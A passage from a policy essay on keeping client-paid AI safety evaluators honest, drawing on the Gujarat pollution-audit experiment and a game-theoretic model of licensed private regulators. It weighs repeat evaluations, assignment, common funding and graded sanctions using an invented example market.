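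If a public evaluator temporarily took on the revoked evaluator's clients, private evaluators could not compete for them. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is much larger than METR or Apollo Research, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A public evaluator's reports could also provide a benchmark for private evaluators' reports, as China Bond Rating's grades did for researchers studying Dagong's rivals.

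### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to keep client-paid evaluators honest comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly audit from a certified firm, which they chose and paid. The regulator could already withdraw an auditor's certification for inaccurate reports and void the auditor's reports on other plants. This threat seems to have had little effect. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant. Many auditors were probably not taking all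 the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
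- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and the colleges repeated some readings there too, without warning the auditors. In the table, which compares the two systems, "just below the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of the legal maximum.

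| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as legal | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system cut false reports that pollution was within the legal limit by about 80 per cent. Auditors still understated pollution slightly on average, so there is no sign that the checks made them too harsh. The bonus may have helped prevent this because it rewarded accuracy, whereas a regulator that punishes only missed failures gives evaluators a reason to exaggerate.

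In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems. When the researchers compared each firm with itself, they found that it reported readings as legal 18 percentage points less often under the new system, so the change in reporting wasn't simply due to better auditors choosing that system.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations with a margin of error of about 0.19. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of plants' readings within the limits hardly changed. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimated reduction to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

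The experiment tested all the parts together, so it can't show which ones mattered. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A reputation for leniency would still win auditors clients if they weren't assigned, and they could take the higher fee and go on inventing results if nobody repeated their readings.

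Weak evidence also suggests that fear can spread without a ban. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate at plants under the old system as well, probably because they realised someone might check them there too.

No auditor lost its certification in the experiment, so it doesn't show how rivals respond to a revocation. For AI, it implies that the power to revoke accreditation may achieve little if nobody checks the evaluators' work. The rest of the reform is harder to apply to AI, because a judgment that a model is safe often can't be checked against a second measurement the way a pollution reading can.

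### Paying evaluators to stay alert

Recent work on AI evaluators is mostly proposals and models, and nobody seems to have measured how evaluators compete. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) presents one of the closest models. In it, governments license private regulators, which do much the same job as accredited evaluators, and AI developers must use one. The regulator first decides whether to invest in good methods. Developers see its choice, then decide whether to skip safety work, which would get them to market sooner but risk a disaster.

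The researchers compare two ways for the government to pay evaluators. The first is a bounty for each unsafe developer caught. This fails because developers behave safely when they face a good evaluator, so the evaluator earns no bounty and stops investing in good methods, and the developers become unsafe again. The second is a regular payment that the government takes back if the evaluator misses an unsafe developer. This rewards the evaluator for deterring bad behaviour as well as for finding it.

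In the simplest case, good methods cost an evaluator 1 more than poor ones, and poor methods catch nobody, so the regular payment has to be more than 1. When the payment is 1.2 and good evaluators catch an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, many evaluators choose good methods, though some become complacent and slip back. In the model, much larger payments would make evaluators too harsh, keeping them strict even where society would benefit from developers taking more risk.

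Taking back a payment, like a fine, punishes an evaluator without freeing its clients. But Bova and colleagues assume that the government finds every unsafe developer the evaluator missed. If the government found only a quarter of them, a careless evaluator would keep three quarters of its payments on average, and the payment would have to exceed 4 instead of 1 to make good methods worthwhile. The model also leaves out collusion between evaluators and developers.

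The researchers warn that a reputation system can act like a bounty if it rates evaluators by how much unsafe behaviour they detect. An evaluator with safe clients might then exaggerate its findings to protect its reputation. An AI regulator would create the same incentive if it treated a long list of alarming findings as proof that an evaluator was strict.

### Rules that could keep rivals strict

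The next table applies several rules, one at a time, to the invented market. Without any of them, revocation leaves two clients in need of a new evaluator, and the rivals have room for both. When the independent body repeats an evaluation, it detects leniency half the time, and the regulator then revokes the evaluator's accreditation.

| Rule | p | g | Specialist (V = 40) | Consultancy (V = 10) |
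|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 10% | 6.5 | Lenient | Lenient |
| An independent body repeats one report in five | 19% | 6.5 | Strict | Lenient |
| The regulator assigns all evaluators | 10% | 0 | Strict | Strict |
| A common fund pays, but developers choose | 10% | 6.5 | Lenient | Lenient |
| The regulator only bars the evaluator from new clients | 6% | 0.5 | Strict | Strict |
| An independent body repeats each freed client's first report | 75% | 6.5 | Strict | Strict |

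**Repeat evaluations.** Brundage and his co-authors loosely estimate that a moderately thorough audit might cost $1 million or more. If each report in the example costs $2 million, repeating one in five of the 12 reports would cost about $4.8 million a year. The main objection is that two careful evaluators may disagree about the same model, so a different result doesn't prove leniency. The independent body could limit this problem by checking simpler things first, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it described and whether rerunning them gives the same results.

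The tests would also have to stay secret, because developers can train their models to pass tests they know. But secrecy may not be enough to make a test measure the right thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of six AI providers and one evaluator. Keeping test questions and their weights private narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. Because the simulation had only one evaluator, it can't show how rival evaluators would compete.

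**Assignment by the regulator** would remove most of the gain from leniency, g, because leniency would no longer attract clients. Developers could still reward a lenient evaluator by offering its staff jobs or giving it better access, so g wouldn't fall to zero. Administration would be cheap, but each new evaluator would have to learn the developer's systems. Duflo and her co-authors suggest assignments of more than a year where that is costly. Purely random assignment would also suit AI badly, because evaluators specialise in different risks, such as deception for Apollo Research and biological risks for SecureBio.

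The strongest objection to assigning clients is that it could remove the reward for inventing better methods, which is a large part of the case for private evaluators. The regulator could address this by assigning freed clients to the evaluators whose reports had held up best under repeat evaluation. Each freed client, worth 10 in the example, would then be a reward for accuracy. But this would give officials a lot of power, and a hostile official could assign a developer an unfriendly evaluator.

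**Payment from a common fund.** Twelve reports at $2 million each would cost $24 million a year, or $4 million per developer. A company just large enough to need a licensed evaluator under the FRONTIER Act would earn about $1.7 billion a year, so its share would be around 0.24 per cent of revenue. A fund achieves little if developers still choose their evaluators, because lenient evaluators still win more contracts. If evaluators were assigned, the fund would also stop developers from bargaining over fees.

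AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. Insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated a developer's risks, so they would have a reason to want accurate evaluations. But Brundage and his co-authors think insurance suits the risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer also can't lose more than its capital, so it has little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse.

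**Published reasons for revocation.** Suppose a ban frees one client, and the specialist thinks a lenient evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of being banned next. If the regulator keeps its reasons secret, the specialist may think a strict evaluator's chance is 6 per cent. Leniency then adds only 1.6 to its expected loss, less than the gain of 3.5, so it becomes lenient. If published reasons lower its estimate for a strict evaluator to 1 per cent, leniency adds 3.6, which is more than the gain, and the specialist stays strict.

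Writing out the reasons for a revocation would take little work compared with repeating evaluations, but a full account could reveal trade secrets, dangerous information or tests that developers could then train for. The regulator could publish a summary and give the other accredited evaluators a fuller version in confidence. Even then, those evaluators might avoid only the specific faults described.

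**Graded sanctions.** The table assumes that a ban on new clients frightens rivals less than full revocation, but both rivals stay strict because the ban frees no existing clients. However, an evaluator with proven faults would keep judging two of the six developers. A second evaluator could repeat all four of the first one's reports each year for about $8 million. That might be too little protection if the first evaluator had hidden a serious danger. Full revocation would then be safer, despite its effect on rivals.

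**Checks on freed clients.** Repeating the first report on each freed client would cost $4 million for two clients and would be needed only after a revocation. In the example, this makes even the consultancy strict, because the checks cover the reports on which leniency would be profitable. But an evaluator could promise a developer leniency after the checks ended, so the regulator would also need to repeat some later reports, without announcing which. Evaluators might also refuse the riskiest freed clients, as the Big Four may have done with some of Andersen's. A public evaluator would then have to take those clients, or no one would assess their models.

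**Monitored return.** An evaluator returning from suspension has less to lose and more clients to regain. If its V has fallen to 20 and leniency would gain it 6, it stays strict only if p is above 30 per cent. If it had one client, repeating one report in five would give a p of only 19 per cent. Repeating both of that client's reports would raise p to 75 per cent, at a cost of $4 million a year.

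Such close supervision might deter developers from hiring the evaluator at all, which would gradually turn the suspension into a revocation in practice. In a market of five evaluators, the regulator would probably want the suspended one back, if only to threaten the others credibly. Monitoring should therefore start on the day the evaluator returns, rather than long afterwards as in Dagong's case, and ease as its reports prove reliable.
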